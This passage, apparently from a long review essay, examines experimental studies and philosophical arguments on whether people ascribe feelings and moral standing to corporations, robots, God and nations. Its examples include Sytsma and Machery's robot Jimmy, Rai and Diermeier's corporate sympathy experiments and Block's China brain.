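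*Do you believe that aliens feel pain?* suggests that people use both kinds of evidence. Participants read about a meeting between a human and an alien and judged how likely it was that the alien had a belief and that it could be in pain. They became more willing to ascribe pain to the alien as the story added suitable behaviour and then humanlike features. Reuter finds some consensus among researchers that physical make-up is central to how people ascribe conscious states, though Phelan and Buckwalter disagree.

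The enchanted chair is the main evidence against the idea that people ascribe feelings only to things with living bodies, since participants thought the chair could be happy or sad. But the chair came to life by magic, and participants may have been used to fairy tales in which enchanted furniture has feelings. Nobody asked them whether the chair was alive. If they thought it was, they may still have believed that only living things feel.

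### The robot that sees red but feels no pain

Huebner's robots acted like people, but Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, used a much simpler robot called Jimmy, with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In one story Jimmy picks out a box of the right colour, and in another it avoids something that would hurt a person. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

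People without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red (5.15) but to deny that it felt pain (2.54). In a further study, they also tended to deny that it felt anger. People with a background in philosophy mostly denied that Jimmy saw red (3.48). Philosophers usually class both seeing red and feeling pain as phenomenal states. If ordinary people did the same, they should have given similar answers about both.

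The result suggests another explanation for the low ratings for Acme's pain. People may consider what each state requires, without having any general view about which things are conscious. Sytsma and Machery first proposed that the important difference was valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever is in it. Reuter reports that people were more willing to say that a robot smelled something neutral than that it smelled bananas or vomit, but Sytsma later gave up the valence account.

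In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma prefers the idea that people think of colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind. On this view, the robot Jimmy can see red because the box is red, but it can't feel pain because there is none in its metal arm. A company has no ankle or tooth for a pain to be in, so people might deny that Acme is in pain whatever they think about living tissue and consciousness. This idea does less to explain why they would deny that Acme feels joy.

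Critics reply that "saw red" is ambiguous. A camera that can tell red from green sees red in one sense without having any experience, and participants may have meant only that. But when Sytsma and Ozdemir asked whether Jimmy "experienced" red, the average answer was not significantly different. Peressini, in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, worries that questions about what a robot sees or feels may make sense only to people who already regard robots as having experiences. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, answers that Peressini's data don't undermine the original conclusion.

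The objection may have more force for states that don't involve anything in the outside world. According to Reuter, people group dreaming and vivid imagining with feelings such as pain, and group seeing colours with thinking and remembering. This fits the very low rating of the sentence in which Acme imagines a purple square, an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful. Nobody has tested whether people would accept that a company sees what its security cameras record. If people accepted this, they would not be dividing a company's states as philosophers do, into conscious states and others.

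### A dispute over reflection, and a robot with a face

Jimmy also poses a problem for the agency model. The robot moves purposefully and reacts to its surroundings, so according to the model people should be inclined to say that it feels pain. Brian Fiala, Arico and Shaun Nichols reply that people probably do have this inclination, but have time to remember that robots are not supposed to have minds. By that reasoning, people should also deny that Jimmy sees, yet participants said that it "saw" the colour. Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that participants used the word only because they had no other way to report that the robot had detected the colour.

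Participants could therefore choose from several descriptions, including that Jimmy "detected green" and "identified the green box". Only 7 of the 25 people (28%) who read about Jimmy chose "saw green", compared with 16 of the 28 (57%) who read about Timmy, a human student doing the same task.

Sytsma points out that something must have gone wrong if barely half the participants thought that an ordinary student who picked out a green box had seen green. He ran four more studies, with a blue box as the target:

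| Change to the study | People who said that Jimmy saw |
|---|---|
| Larger sample with little or no philosophical training | 42% |
| "Saw blue" becomes "saw the blue box" | Slightly over half |
| "Saw" comes first in the list | A larger majority |
| "Detected" no longer in the list | A majority well beyond chance (p = 0.002) |

Björnsson and Shepherd call these results ambiguous because the figures stay fairly close to half. That seems fair for the first two changes but less so for the last, where people who only meant that Jimmy had processed the information could still choose "identified" or "located". Encouraging people to think harder doesn't seem to change their minds either. In earlier experiments, most participants still said that Jimmy saw blue when the story was printed so poorly that they had to read it slowly, and their answers were unrelated to their scores on a test of how readily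 people question their first impressions.

Sytsma and Machery also gave Jimmy a face with changing expressions on a computer screen. People still tended to say that it saw blue and to deny that it felt pain. This is the most direct test of a surface cue, and it suggests that a friendly mascot wouldn't make people much more likely to ascribe feelings to a company. The result is compatible with the agency model, because the model allows people to overrule their first reaction and participants had time to do so. Gray (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposes that a more thoroughly humanlike appearance does prompt people to ascribe experience to machines, and that this is why such machines are unnerving. A face on a screen may not be humanlike enough to have that effect.

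### God and Google

God is a useful comparison because a god without a body has no face, doesn't move and isn't made of other people. God scored high on agency and low on experience in the survey by Gray and colleagues. Knobe reports in Scientific American that the same researchers later compared God directly with Google, and that the two "elicited exactly the same pattern of responses".

The match is evidence that composition isn't a complete explanation, since God is a single mind and still scored low on feelings. It is also hard to reconcile with the agency model, because people ascribe thoughts to God even though God offers none of the visible cues. The lack of a living body fits both cases best.

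But people may have different reasons in each case. Someone might think that God can't be afraid because nothing could threaten God, and that Google can't be afraid because there is nobody there to be afraid. Religious stories also describe God as angry or pleased, and a study could test whether readers of such a story would rate God's anger as high as readers of the patent story rated the law firm's guilt. Knobe gives no figures for the comparison, and two beings can show the same pattern of higher and lower answers even if one scores much lower throughout.

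### How the explanations do

No single explanation predicts all the results, and the best combination probably depends on the feeling. Groups' lack of a living body explains well why people deny them pain, since people tend to deny pain even to robots that behave like living things. It explains emotions less well, since people gave caring firms fairly high ratings for feelings and rated a law firm's guilt about as high as a lawyer's. Explanations based on behaviour, members and context fit those results better.

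No one has properly tested, separately from other explanations, the idea that people object to minds made of other minds. A researcher could describe an alien with a living body that cries out when injured, and tell half the participants that the alien consists of thousands of tiny thinking creatures. If those participants were much less willing than the others to say it feels pain, that would show that composition matters even when body and behaviour stay the same.

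The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only one. "Yes" means that people would ascribe feelings to the being, and "no" means that they wouldn't. The robot behaves like a person, and the firm is mentioned in a sentence without further context. Nobody has tested a close-knit charity in exactly this form, so the last column relies on the studies of caring organizations, which measured general feelings and emotions, not physical pain.

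| Explanation | Firm | Robot | God | Enchanted chair | Close-knit charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No living body | No: held | No: held for sensations, mixed for happiness | No: held | No: failed, unless people think it is alive | No: untested, similar cases count against it |
| Made of other minds | No: held | Yes: failed for sensations | Yes: failed | Yes: held | No: untested, similar cases count against it |
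| Can't behave as if it feels | No: held | Yes: failed for sensations | Depends on what people think God does: untested | Yes: held | Yes, if it acts with feeling: untested, similar cases support it |
| Lacks surface cues | No: held | Yes at first glance: untested; a face made no difference on reflection | No: held, but people also ascribe thoughts | Yes, because it talks and complains: held | No, unless context makes it seem like an agent: untested |
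| Cold members and goals | No: held | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Yes: untested, similar cases support it |
| Missing context | No: held | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Yes, with a story about it: untested, similar cases support it |

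## Experiments on harm, sympathy and blame

Beliefs about what a company can feel matter most when the company causes or suffers harm. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, agency, which includes the ability to plan, was associated with deserving punishment, while experience, which includes the ability to feel, was associated with deserving protection from harm. People who think a company can plan but not feel should therefore blame it readily but be reluctant to pity it.

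However, harming a company can mean several things. A rival that wins half of Acme's customers with a better product damages Acme's interests without wronging it. A supplier who sends Acme a forged invoice wrongs it, even if an accountant spots the forgery and Acme loses nothing. A person can accept both claims and still find it absurd to say that Acme suffered.

Courts sometimes have to draw the same distinction. Quintelier cites a Philippine court that denied corporations "moral damages" because they have "no feelings, no emotions and no sense". Moral damages are mainly compensation for suffering, so a court could refuse them and still order a thief to repay a company. In an American case, an AT&T representative argued that the company had privacy rights because the organization itself, not just the people in it, could be embarrassed.

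A moral patient is a being that can *itself* be harmed or wronged. Stealing from Acme also takes money from its owners, so people who condemn the theft may be thinking only of the owners.

### Villains and victims

In *Corporations are Cyborgs*, Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier report four experiments on how people react to companies as wrongdoers and as victims. Participants got angry at companies that did wrong but felt little sympathy for companies that were wronged. The less participants thought a victim could feel, the less they sympathized with it.

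The gap in sympathy disappeared among senior executives, who also saw companies as more capable of feeling than other participants did. It also disappeared when the researchers made Google seem more human. A sports team, which participants saw as high in experience and low in agency, drew more sympathy and less anger than companies did.

The Google result is the most informative of these because only the company's presentation changed. Executives differ from other people in many ways besides their view of corporate minds, and they may well imagine being in charge of a troubled company they read about. A sports team has players and fans whose disappointment is easy to picture. Even the humanized Google may have drawn more sympathy partly because people liked it more.

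Quartz's *The scientific explanation for why we get so mad at corporations*, an article based on the book *The Mind Club*, points out that when a company goes bankrupt, people may feel sad for its employees but rarely pity the company. It advises companies not to present themselves as victims, since "no one buys the suffering of an entity that can't cry". *Strategic consequences of being unsympathetic* (Rai and Diermeier, 2018), a follow-up to the four experiments, concludes that for-profit companies benefit more than individuals do from focusing on responsibility.

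### What a mediation analysis can show

Rai and Diermeier linked sympathy to perceived experience using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Quintelier used the same method in the experiments on caring and profit-seeking grocery chains.

In Quintelier's third experiment, 51 people rated the moral standing of one of the two firms on a seven-point scale. After an adjustment for nationality, the caring firm scored 0.92 points higher. It also scored 1.19 points higher on experience. Each extra point of experience went with an extra 0.32 points of moral standing among people who had read about the same firm and gave similar answers about its agency and its employees. Perceived experience therefore accounts for 0.38 points (1.19 × 0.32), or about two-fifths, of the difference in moral standing. The sample was small, so this estimate is rough,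 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.88 points.

In that multiplication, the 1.19 is better evidence of cause than the 0.32. Quintelier randomly assigned participants to read about different firms, so the description must have caused the 1.19-point difference, apart from chance. But participants formed their own beliefs about the firm's feelings, so the 0.32 is only a correlation. People who liked the firm may have given it high scores for everything. Others may have first decided that the firm deserved protection and then credited it with feelings to match. The analysis gives the same result in each case.

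Quintelier also found no significant effect of the description beyond what the intermediate steps explained, and calls this total mediation. That claim is too strong, because the remaining effect was 0.22 points and a study of 51 people could easily miss a real effect of that size.

The same limits apply to Rai and Diermeier's analysis. Their data fit the idea that people pity companies less because they think companies can't feel. To show that this belief is the cause, researchers have to change people's beliefs about a company's feelings without changing anything else. This is hard because a description that makes a company seem more sensitive usually makes it seem nicer as well.

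### Protection without much feeling

Quintelier measured moral standing with five questions: how wrong it would be to harm the firm, how wrong to steal from it, whether it deserves compassion, whether it deserves protection from harm, and how important it would be to protect it if it were in danger. The table gives the averages of all five. Cohen's d here is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

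| Experiment | Participants | Caring firm | Profit-seeking firm | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 5.62 | 4.82 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 164 | 5.38 | 4.96 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 185 | 5.38 | 4.68 | 0.60 |

People consistently gave the caring firm more moral standing. In the mediation analysis of the fifth experiment, the firm's perceived experience accounted for about half of the difference, and the firm's agency and its employees' experience accounted for smaller parts. The fourth experiment's analysis is hard to interpret because it divides a total effect of 0.86 points, although the two averages differ by only 0.42.

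The same participants rated the profit-seeking firm's capacity for feeling at or below the midpoint of the scale, but rated its moral standing well above the midpoint. They apparently thought it was wrong to harm or rob the firm even though they didn't think it felt much.

The five questions, however, combine different kinds of harm. Theft can be wrong even if the victim doesn't suffer, while compassion is normally a response to suffering. If participants gave the profit-seeking firm 7 for theft and 2 for compassion, the average would hide the difference. They might also have condemned the theft because it wronged the owners. Quintelier asked whether employees can feel, but not whether stealing from the firm wrongs anyone else.

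Some participants may simply have thought that a decent firm deserves better treatment. They would then be treating moral standing as a kind of reward, though people don't usually think a baby or a dog has to earn it.

### About as much a person as an ant

Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan studied the broader question of how similar people think a corporation is to a person. According to Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person*, thousands of online participants across five studies considered the average corporation about as similar to a person as an ant is.

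The comparison is easy to misread because an ant and a corporation can get the same score for different reasons. The ant may get it because it is alive and may feel something, and the corporation because it plans and keeps promises. The score is also a poor guide to which rights people would grant. Corporations can own property, sign contracts and sue, but hardly anyone would give ants those rights.

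Strohminger and Jordan found that companies seem more like persons when they seem more moral. They collected ratings of Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson in 2018, before either company made a COVID-19 vaccine, and later surveyed more than 1,000 people about them. Corporations in general seemed less like persons during the pandemic than before it, but the decline was smaller for these two. The researchers could not assign vaccines to companies at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, though it concerns real companies.

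In another study, almost 600 people read company mission statements. They were willing to grant more legal personhood to a company that promised to "think deeply" and "solve problems creatively" than to one that emphasized algorithms and automation. Statements about sustainability and community had a similar effect compared with statements about growth and profit.

The most useful experiment on causation had participants argue one side of a debate. Those who had to argue that corporations have minds were then willing to grant corporations, on average, more than one additional right. Arguing that corporations are moral had a weaker effect. Arguments about the minds and morals of ants also made people more willing to grant ants rights.

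In this experiment, Strohminger and Jordan changed what people thought about corporate minds instead of only measuring it. But participants who had just defended corporate minds in writing may have wanted to be consistent with what they wrote. It is also unclear what sort of mind they meant. One participant argued that a corporation has a mind because it is made up of people, who have minds, and then that NASA can build a space shuttle although no employee knows exactly how. Only the second argument is about the group itself rather than its members, and neither concerns feelings.

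### Sympathy for a business or for its owners

People might pity a company more when they think of the people in it. Tang and Gray (2021), in *Feeling empathy for organizations*, tested this with small businesses in trouble. In one experiment, some participants read about "SunTools, an organization which produces electric tools", owned and run by Abby, Cameron and Ed. Others read about Abby, Cameron and Ed, who own and run SunTools. Both versions gave the same facts.

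In the table, empathy means compassion and concern, rated from 1 to 7. The table omits a further condition from each of the fourth and fifth experiments. The values of d for these two experiments come from the published averages.

| Experiment | Participants | Business | Presented as an organization | Presented as its members | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417 | Tool maker with three owners | 4.71 | 5.22 | 0.40 |
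| 2 | 347 | Firm of eight people, shown on a chart | 5.04 | 5.34 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 315 | Co-operative of 20 workers | 4.58 | 5.48 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 246 | Firm with a named owner | 4.81 | 5.43 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 554 | Restaurant, read about with detachment | 4.10 | 4.39 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 399 | Same restaurant, no instruction about empathy | 5.65 | 5.85 | 0.20 |

Participants felt more empathy for the members in every experiment, though the difference was mostly small and only just reached significance in the last one (p = 0.050). They also felt a fair amount of empathy for the organizations. This seems to differ from Rai and Diermeier's results, but the businesses were all small, and most participants were very likely aware that the owners were in trouble too.

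In the fourth experiment, the additional participants read about the firm as an organization and then wrote three words describing what had happened to the owner and employees. Their empathy averaged 5.49, about the same as when the story presented the people first. So briefly reminding participants of the people in the firm was enough to remove the difference.

This suggests that much of the sympathy people feel for a struggling business is for the people who depend on it. People apparently don't always take a business's name to mean its members, as with the accounting firm that Cooley and colleagues described.

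Tang and Gray propose that people feel more empathy for the members because the members seem more human. Their mediation analyses fit this explanation, but they acknowledge that the analyses also fit other causal orders, and that researchers have to manipulate how human the members seem to find the direction of cause. In their third experiment, the gap in empathy was smaller among people who tend to see human qualities in fish and robots (0.57 points) than among people who don't (1.27 points).

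The fifth experiment tested a later step, from empathy to a sense of unfairness. Participants told to feel compassion while reading about the restaurant's owners rated the owners' misfortune as more unfair (5.93) than those told to stay detached (5.39). This is good evidence that the instruction changed their judgments. But nobody was told to feel compassion while reading about the restaurant as an organization, so we can't tell from this experiment how much compassion explains the effect of the wording. Among participants told to stay detached, ratings were almost the same whether they read about the owners (5.39) or the organization (5.38).

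Empathy also affected behaviour less than it affected ratings. In the last experiment, participants wrote an appeal for help on the restaurant's behalf. Those who had read about the owners wrote 86 words on average and those who had read about the organization wrote 79, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

### Unsatisfying punishments and sincere apologies

Punishing a company may seem pointless if it can't feel. In *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness*, Tang and Gray contrast two cases. Toyota paid a $1.2 billion fine for knowingly selling cars with defective accelerators, and people still demanded tougher sanctions. The drug company Valeant paid about a tenth as much for price gouging, and people seemed more satisfied, perhaps because its chief executive also lost their job.

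Tang and Gray tested whether a visible chief executive makes a company seem more able to feel. They had 302 people read about a manufacturer. Those who saw a picture of its chief executive rated the company's capacity for feeling at 4.11 out of 7, compared with 3.58 among those who saw its headquarters (d = 0.29). Another group rated the chief executive's own capacity at 5.52, so people didn't simply confuse the company with its boss.

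In the next experiments, an electronics firm used child labour, and angry members of the public sent threats to either its headquarters or its chief executive. In the last two, a restaurant gave customers food poisoning and then apologized on social media, through either its chief executive's account or an account with its logo.

| Experiment | Participants | Participants rated | Chief executive | Headquarters or logo | d |
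|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 200 | Suffering | 4.85 | 3.84 | 0.64 |
| Threats | 200 | Satisfaction with punishment | 3.27 | 2.79 | 0.35 |
| Threats to all staff or to the chief executive | 300 | Suffering | 4.63 | 4.07 | 0.35 |
| Threats to all staff or to the chief executive | 300 | Satisfaction with punishment | 3.13 | 2.73 | 0.28 |
| Apology | 322 | Sincerity | 4.80 | 4.24 | 0.33 |
| Apology | 322 | Forgiveness | 4.25 | 3.73 | 0.35 |
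| More formal apology | 601 | Sincerity | 5.01 | 4.65 | 0.24 |
| More formal apology | 601 | Forgiveness | 4.20 | 3.78 | 0.28 |

The effects are fairly small but consistent, and a preregistered repeat of the first experiment on threats, with 668 people, gave the same pattern. The evidence from the last experiment is a little weaker because Tang and Gray enlarged the sample after finding no significant effect of the chief executive on perceived feeling, which makes a false positive more likely. An apology from a waiter worked no better than one from the logo, so a human face alone isn't enough to make an apology more effective.

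The questions about suffering did not specify whose. A participant who read that someone had threatened the chief executive could rate suffering as high just because threats frighten people. The satisfaction may therefore have come from a person's suffering rather than the company's. Satisfaction was below the midpoint in every condition, perhaps partly because many participants disapproved of sending threats to anyone. Tang and Gray worry that the public may enjoy seeing one chief executive after another disgraced while nobody fixes the underlying problem.

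The pair's 2023 study compares organizations with emotional members and goals to ones with calculating members and goals, so it doesn't rely on a single boss. Magnus-Sharpe reports that when an organization seemed to have a humanlike capacity for feeling, participants found its apology for wrongdoing more sincere and forgave it more readily. An apology normally expresses remorse, so it is not surprising that people discount one from an organization they think can't feel any. But describing the employees as emotional may have led participants to think the staff were sorry.

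### Whether blame assumes that a company can feel bad

Amy Sepinwall argues in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Unemotional Corporation* that corporations aren't persons because they can't feel emotion. One of her arguments is that knowing right from wrong requires imagining how it feels to be a victim. The other is that blame makes people feel terrible, which may be a large part of its purpose. If she is right, people who blame a company either assume it can feel bad or are doing something that makes little sense.

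The experiments suggest that people don't need this assumption. Rai and Diermeier's participants were angry at companies that they thought incapable of feeling pain. Michael and Szigeti's participants readily blamed a board or company for environmental harm, though nothing suggested that it might feel guilty.

Blame seems to depend more on whether people can see an organization as a single agent. *Consequences of Perceiving Organization Members as a Unified Entity* reports that people blame an organization more for its members' wrongdoing when the members seem more unified. Knight and Goldstein (2026) argue that firms with complex, fragmented structures partly escape reputational damage after misconduct because the public can't easily tell who is responsible. Neither finding is obviously connected to feelings.

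Sepinwall's account fits punishment better than blame. People can judge that a company acted badly and should pay, then find the payment unsatisfying because nobody seems to feel it. Tang and Gray's results roughly fit the idea that people blame the company for what it did but want some person to feel bad about it.

People who blame a company may actually be thinking of its managers. A researcher could test this by asking people about a company that covered up a poisoning 60 years ago and has since replaced all its staff. If people still blamed the company, and also denied that it could feel guilty, their blame would not depend on the feelings of the company or of the people responsible.

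Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that a company can do everything morally important that guilt does, even if it feels nothing. They imagine a chemical company, Acme, that is plausibly accused of polluting a river. After a quick investigation, its board adopts the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant, donates to environmental causes and begins an expensive cleanup. Employees gradually become more careful, and environmental caution becomes normal at the company.

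Björnsson and Hess call such a state a "moral equivalent" of guilt. They argue that Acme could be in this state even if none of its employees believed the company had done wrong, because employees routinely carry out policies they disagree with. Acme may also compensate victims because its settled policy is that one should do so after causing harm, even when it is costly, rather than for public relations.

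Sepinwall objects that guilt has to hurt. Björnsson and Hess reply that pain satisfies an angry victim because it disrupts the wrongdoer's life and the wrongdoer wants to avoid it. They argue that when a company tries to change its values, the new values conflict with its old habits and commitments, and the company is motivated to avoid that conflict too. They think this conflict can satisfy the desire for retribution as well as pain can.

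This seems doubtful as a description of what people want, because an angry public is unlikely to find a difficult reorganization as satisfying as seeing the chief executive disgraced. It is more persuasive as an account of what responsibility requires, since victims mostly need Acme to admit the harm, pay for it and stop. The argument is also conditional, since Björnsson and Hess claim only that if companies can have states equivalent to beliefs and desires, they can have states equivalent to guilt. A reader who finds corporate guilt absurd can respond by rejecting corporate beliefs as well.

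### Whether a company can be a victim

Being responsible is different from being a moral patient. Quintelier gives the example of babies, whom people protect but don't blame. Björnsson and Hess deny that their argument implies companies are moral patients. Other philosophers think companies do have moral standing, but disagree about why.

Kenneth Silver argued in 2019 that we can attribute moral standing to corporations because they are sentient. Vaidya (2025), in *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, agrees that we can, but argues that moral standing requires intelligence tied to preferences, which corporations have, rather than sentience.

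Silver's argument depends on a claim that most people seem to reject, at least for pain. Vaidya's argument doesn't depend on that claim, and it can explain how someone might wrong Acme by frustrating its plans even though Acme feels nothing. But Vaidya has to explain why frustrating a preference matters morally when nobody minds. If Acme's board abandons a plan to open a factory, and no employee, owner or customer is worse off, it is hard to see who has lost anything.

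Sepinwall thinks that little of practical importance depends on whether corporations are persons, because people's interests can justify most corporate rights. When Alabama demanded the membership lists of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People during the civil rights movement, the organization successfully asserted a right to keep them private. That right protected its members, whether or not the organization was a person. Similarly, a court can convict a company to deter others, or spare it because a conviction would hurt innocent employees. Few people would want companies to vote, even if companies turned out to be persons.

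## Whether intuitions against group consciousness are evidence

Silver's claim that corporations are sentient conflicts with what most people seem to think, at least about pain. Whether this counts against the claim depends on how people form that opinion. Philosophers have mostly argued about this using an imaginary case in which a whole nation imitates a brain, which is much stranger than any company.

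### A nation that imitates a brain

The case challenges functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that, for functionalists, what makes something a particular type of mental state is its role in a system, not what the system is made of. On a very simple version, pain might be whatever state results from skin damage and leads to worry and a cry of "ouch".

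Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine into its second state. In the second state, another nickel produces a Coke, and a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change. These rules define both states completely, so it doesn't matter whether the machine contains cogs or chips. Nobody thinks the machine wants dimes, but some functionalists suppose that a vastly longer set of rules could describe a human mind.

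Block imagines the government of China getting a billion citizens to carry out such rules for an hour. Each citizen has a two-way radio and one simple task, and satellites display a symbol for the system's current state. Together, the citizens control an artificial body by radio, and it behaves just as a particular person would.

1. If functionalism is true, anything organized in the same way as a human mind has the same mental states, including experiences.
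2. The nation and its artificial body could be organized in the same way as a human mind.
3. It seems plain that they would have no experiences.
4. So functionalism is false.

Some critics attack the second step. Block answers the complaint that a nation would be too slow by noting that we might meet intelligent aliens whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films. According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland calculated that the system would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. Nobody can picture that many, so a reader's reaction to a billion people with radios may be a poor guide to a system large enough to work. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* grants that China's population is too small, but maintains that the case still makes sense and that it is fair to ask whether such a system would have a mind like ours.

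The philosopher Hilary Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain has parts that could each feel pain themselves. He wanted to rule out swarms of bees, and his rule resembles Knobe and Prinz's suggestion about minds made of other minds. Block answers by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships in patterns that mimic the particles of ordinary matter. A traveller settles among them, eats food grown from this imitation matter, and after a few years consists mostly of it. Block thinks the traveller would feel pain just as before. If so, being made of other minds doesn't in itself prevent something from feeling.

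The third step is the intuition itself, but Block doesn't rest his case on it. He calls such intuitions "notoriously fallible" and points out that people once found it obvious that the earth doesn't move. He argues that we should reject a theory with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, can't explain the absurdity away, and have no good reason to believe the theory. He accepts that someone might yet explain the absurdity away. In an abridged version, *The China Brain*, he concludes only that functionalists have the burden of proof.

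According to Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to a volume on his work, Block holds that the nation would have beliefs and desires but no experiences. He therefore divides mental states in much the same way as people who say that Acme has intentions but not pains, though his reasons come from theories of representation and consciousness.

### Whether a varying intuition can carry weight

Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian used their comparison of American and Hong Kong students to weaken the third step. They argue that people's ideas about what can have a mind depend partly on their ideas about what can act, and that social pressures shape these ideas about action differently in different places. They conclude that philosophers should be wary of relying on the intuition.

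This is a debunking argument, which tries to show that people hold a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, not that the belief is false. Variation alone does not show this. If two thermometers give different readings, at least one is wrong, but the other may be accurate. Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian also warn that a general tendency to ascribe minds to groups would not show that groups have them.

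A defender of Block can reply that the surveys tested a different judgment. Participants rated short sentences about companies, and such sentences can sound natural or odd for many reasons. Block's readers know that the nation is organized exactly like a human mind, and they have time to consider objections before deciding. Acme isn't organized like a human mind, so even a convinced functionalist could deny that it feels pain. People's answers about Acme are therefore poor evidence of what they would say about Block's nation, and even poorer evidence of what they would say after thinking it over.

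This reply succeeds against the surveys, but it doesn't show that the considered judgment is reliable. List quotes Huebner's remark that it is just as hard to imagine consciousness in a mass of neurons, skin, blood and bones as in a group. Block had raised this problem himself, asking whether "quivering gray stuff" is any more plausible a seat of experience than a group of little men. He answers that we know we have both brains and experiences, so we know that brains can produce experiences.

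That is a good reason to trust what we know about brains over our intuitions. But it also means that our intuitions about which physical things could be conscious mislead us in the one case we can check for ourselves, so we seem to have little reason to trust them much further in a case we can't check.

Block has another argument that doesn't depend on intuition. Somebody designed the nation to imitate a person, so the design fully explains why its artificial body winces, and the wincing is no evidence of pain. This removes a reason to think the nation feels something, but gives no reason to think it feels nothing. The argument also barely applies to real groups, since nobody designed the United States or Acme to behave like a human being.

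### When a denial counts as evidence

People's denial that groups have feelings is evidence against group feelings only if that denial would be less likely if groups did have feelings. If people would deny group feelings 90% of the time whether or not groups had any, their denial would not change the odds that groups have feelings.

Suppose people would deny that groups have feelings 90% of the time if groups had none, but 60% of the time if groups had some. A denial is then 1.5 times as likely if groups have no feelings (90 ÷ 60), so under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, it multiplies the odds that groups have none by 1.5. Someone who started at even odds should become 60% confident that groups have no feelings, and someone who started at 80% confidence should become about 86% confident.

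These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the second one without already knowing of a group that has feelings. But each explanation of why people deny feelings to groups gives some idea of whether the two percentages would differ.

| Why people deny feelings to groups | Would their answers change if groups did feel? | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| No living body | No, a company has no body in either case | About 1 |
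| Made of other minds | No, it has members in either case | About 1 |
| Can't behave as if it feels | Perhaps, if feelings would change what it does | Possibly above 1 |
| Lacks surface cues | No, it has no eyes or face in either case | About 1 |
| Cold members and goals | Probably not, since the image of business would stay the same | About 1 |
| Missing context | No, a bare sentence sounds odd in either case | About 1 |

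The first row needs a qualification. Perhaps only living bodies can feel, in which case people who deny that groups have feelings because groups lack bodies are right. But we would need evidence from biology or a theory of consciousness to establish this, and people's opinions would add nothing to that evidence.

Behaviour is the most promising basis for treating the denial as evidence, because feelings presumably affect what a creature does. But if people deny that Acme feels joy only because it can't laugh, the factor is again about 1, since Acme couldn't laugh even if it were joyful. The factor rises only if people are responding to things that a company with feelings would do differently. If people are that sensitive, the high ratings that Wu and colleagues' participants gave a law firm's guilt would be evidence that groups do have feelings.

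Surveying more people wouldn't add much evidence. If ten independent denials each multiplied the odds against group consciousness by 1.5, together they would multiply those odds by about 58. But if all ten people deny that Acme feels pain because it has no body, they are all applying the same rule, and their answers together provide little more evidence than one answer would.

A philosopher might object that this treats an intuition like an instrument reading, when it could be more like a judgment in mathematics. Mathematicians are right to believe that there are infinitely many prime numbers because they can follow a proof, even though the numbers don't cause the belief. Similarly, Block's readers may understand something about what experience requires, but they should then be able to say what the requirement is, so that others can examine it. Block makes a start by suggesting that the intuition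 partly reflects the "not unreasonable" view that our mental states depend on our having the psychology or neurophysiology that we have. This view may be true, but the case for it has to come from the study of minds and brains.

### Common sense and the conscious United States

Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (2013) gives a more general reason not to reject a theory just because one of its consequences sounds absurd. Schwitzgebel calls a position bizarre if most people without special training are confident that it is false. He argues that every well-developed theory of the mind is bizarre in some respect, whether it treats the mind as material, immaterial or some combination of the two.

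Materialists, who think that everything is made of matter, have trouble saying who can feel pain. If they say that only beings with brains like ours can, they have to deny it to imaginary aliens who learn English from television, write novels about their agonies and marry into human families, but whose insides are hydraulics or a billion bugs. Schwitzgebel expects most people to find this outrageous. If materialists say instead that any state with the right causes and effects is pain, they have to accept that a suitable arrangement of beer cans and wire, powered by windmills and controlling a marionette, could feel pain. Schwitzgebel thinks that combining the two answers has bizarre consequences too.

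Schwitzgebel argues that common sense contradicts itself on such questions, so no consistent theory could agree with all of it. Common sense also has a poor record in physics, probability and other subjects far from everyday life. He still treats it as a starting point that we should abandon only for a sufficiently good reason.

If he is right, Block can't refute functionalism just by pointing to an absurd consequence, since its rivals have absurd consequences too. Block could still argue that a conscious nation is *more* absurd than anything the rivals imply, but he would have to compare whole theories to show this.

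Schwitzgebel relies largely on his own judgment about what most people think, and he may be wrong in places. He recommends starting from specialists' impressions of what other people believe and testing the contentious cases. Participants in McLaughlin and Rose's study largely denied that robots behaving exactly like living things had sensations, so people might object less than he expects if a theory denied consciousness to hydraulic aliens. But aliens might seem alive in a way that robots don't, and his argument doesn't depend on this case because it requires only that each theory conflict with common sense somewhere.

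In a 2015 paper, Schwitzgebel applied similar reasoning to a real group, the United States. As List reports, he argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists need criteria for consciousness broad enough to include both small mammals and intelligent aliens. The United States seems to meet such criteria because it processes and integrates a huge amount of information, monitors itself and has long responded to its surroundings in sophisticated ways.

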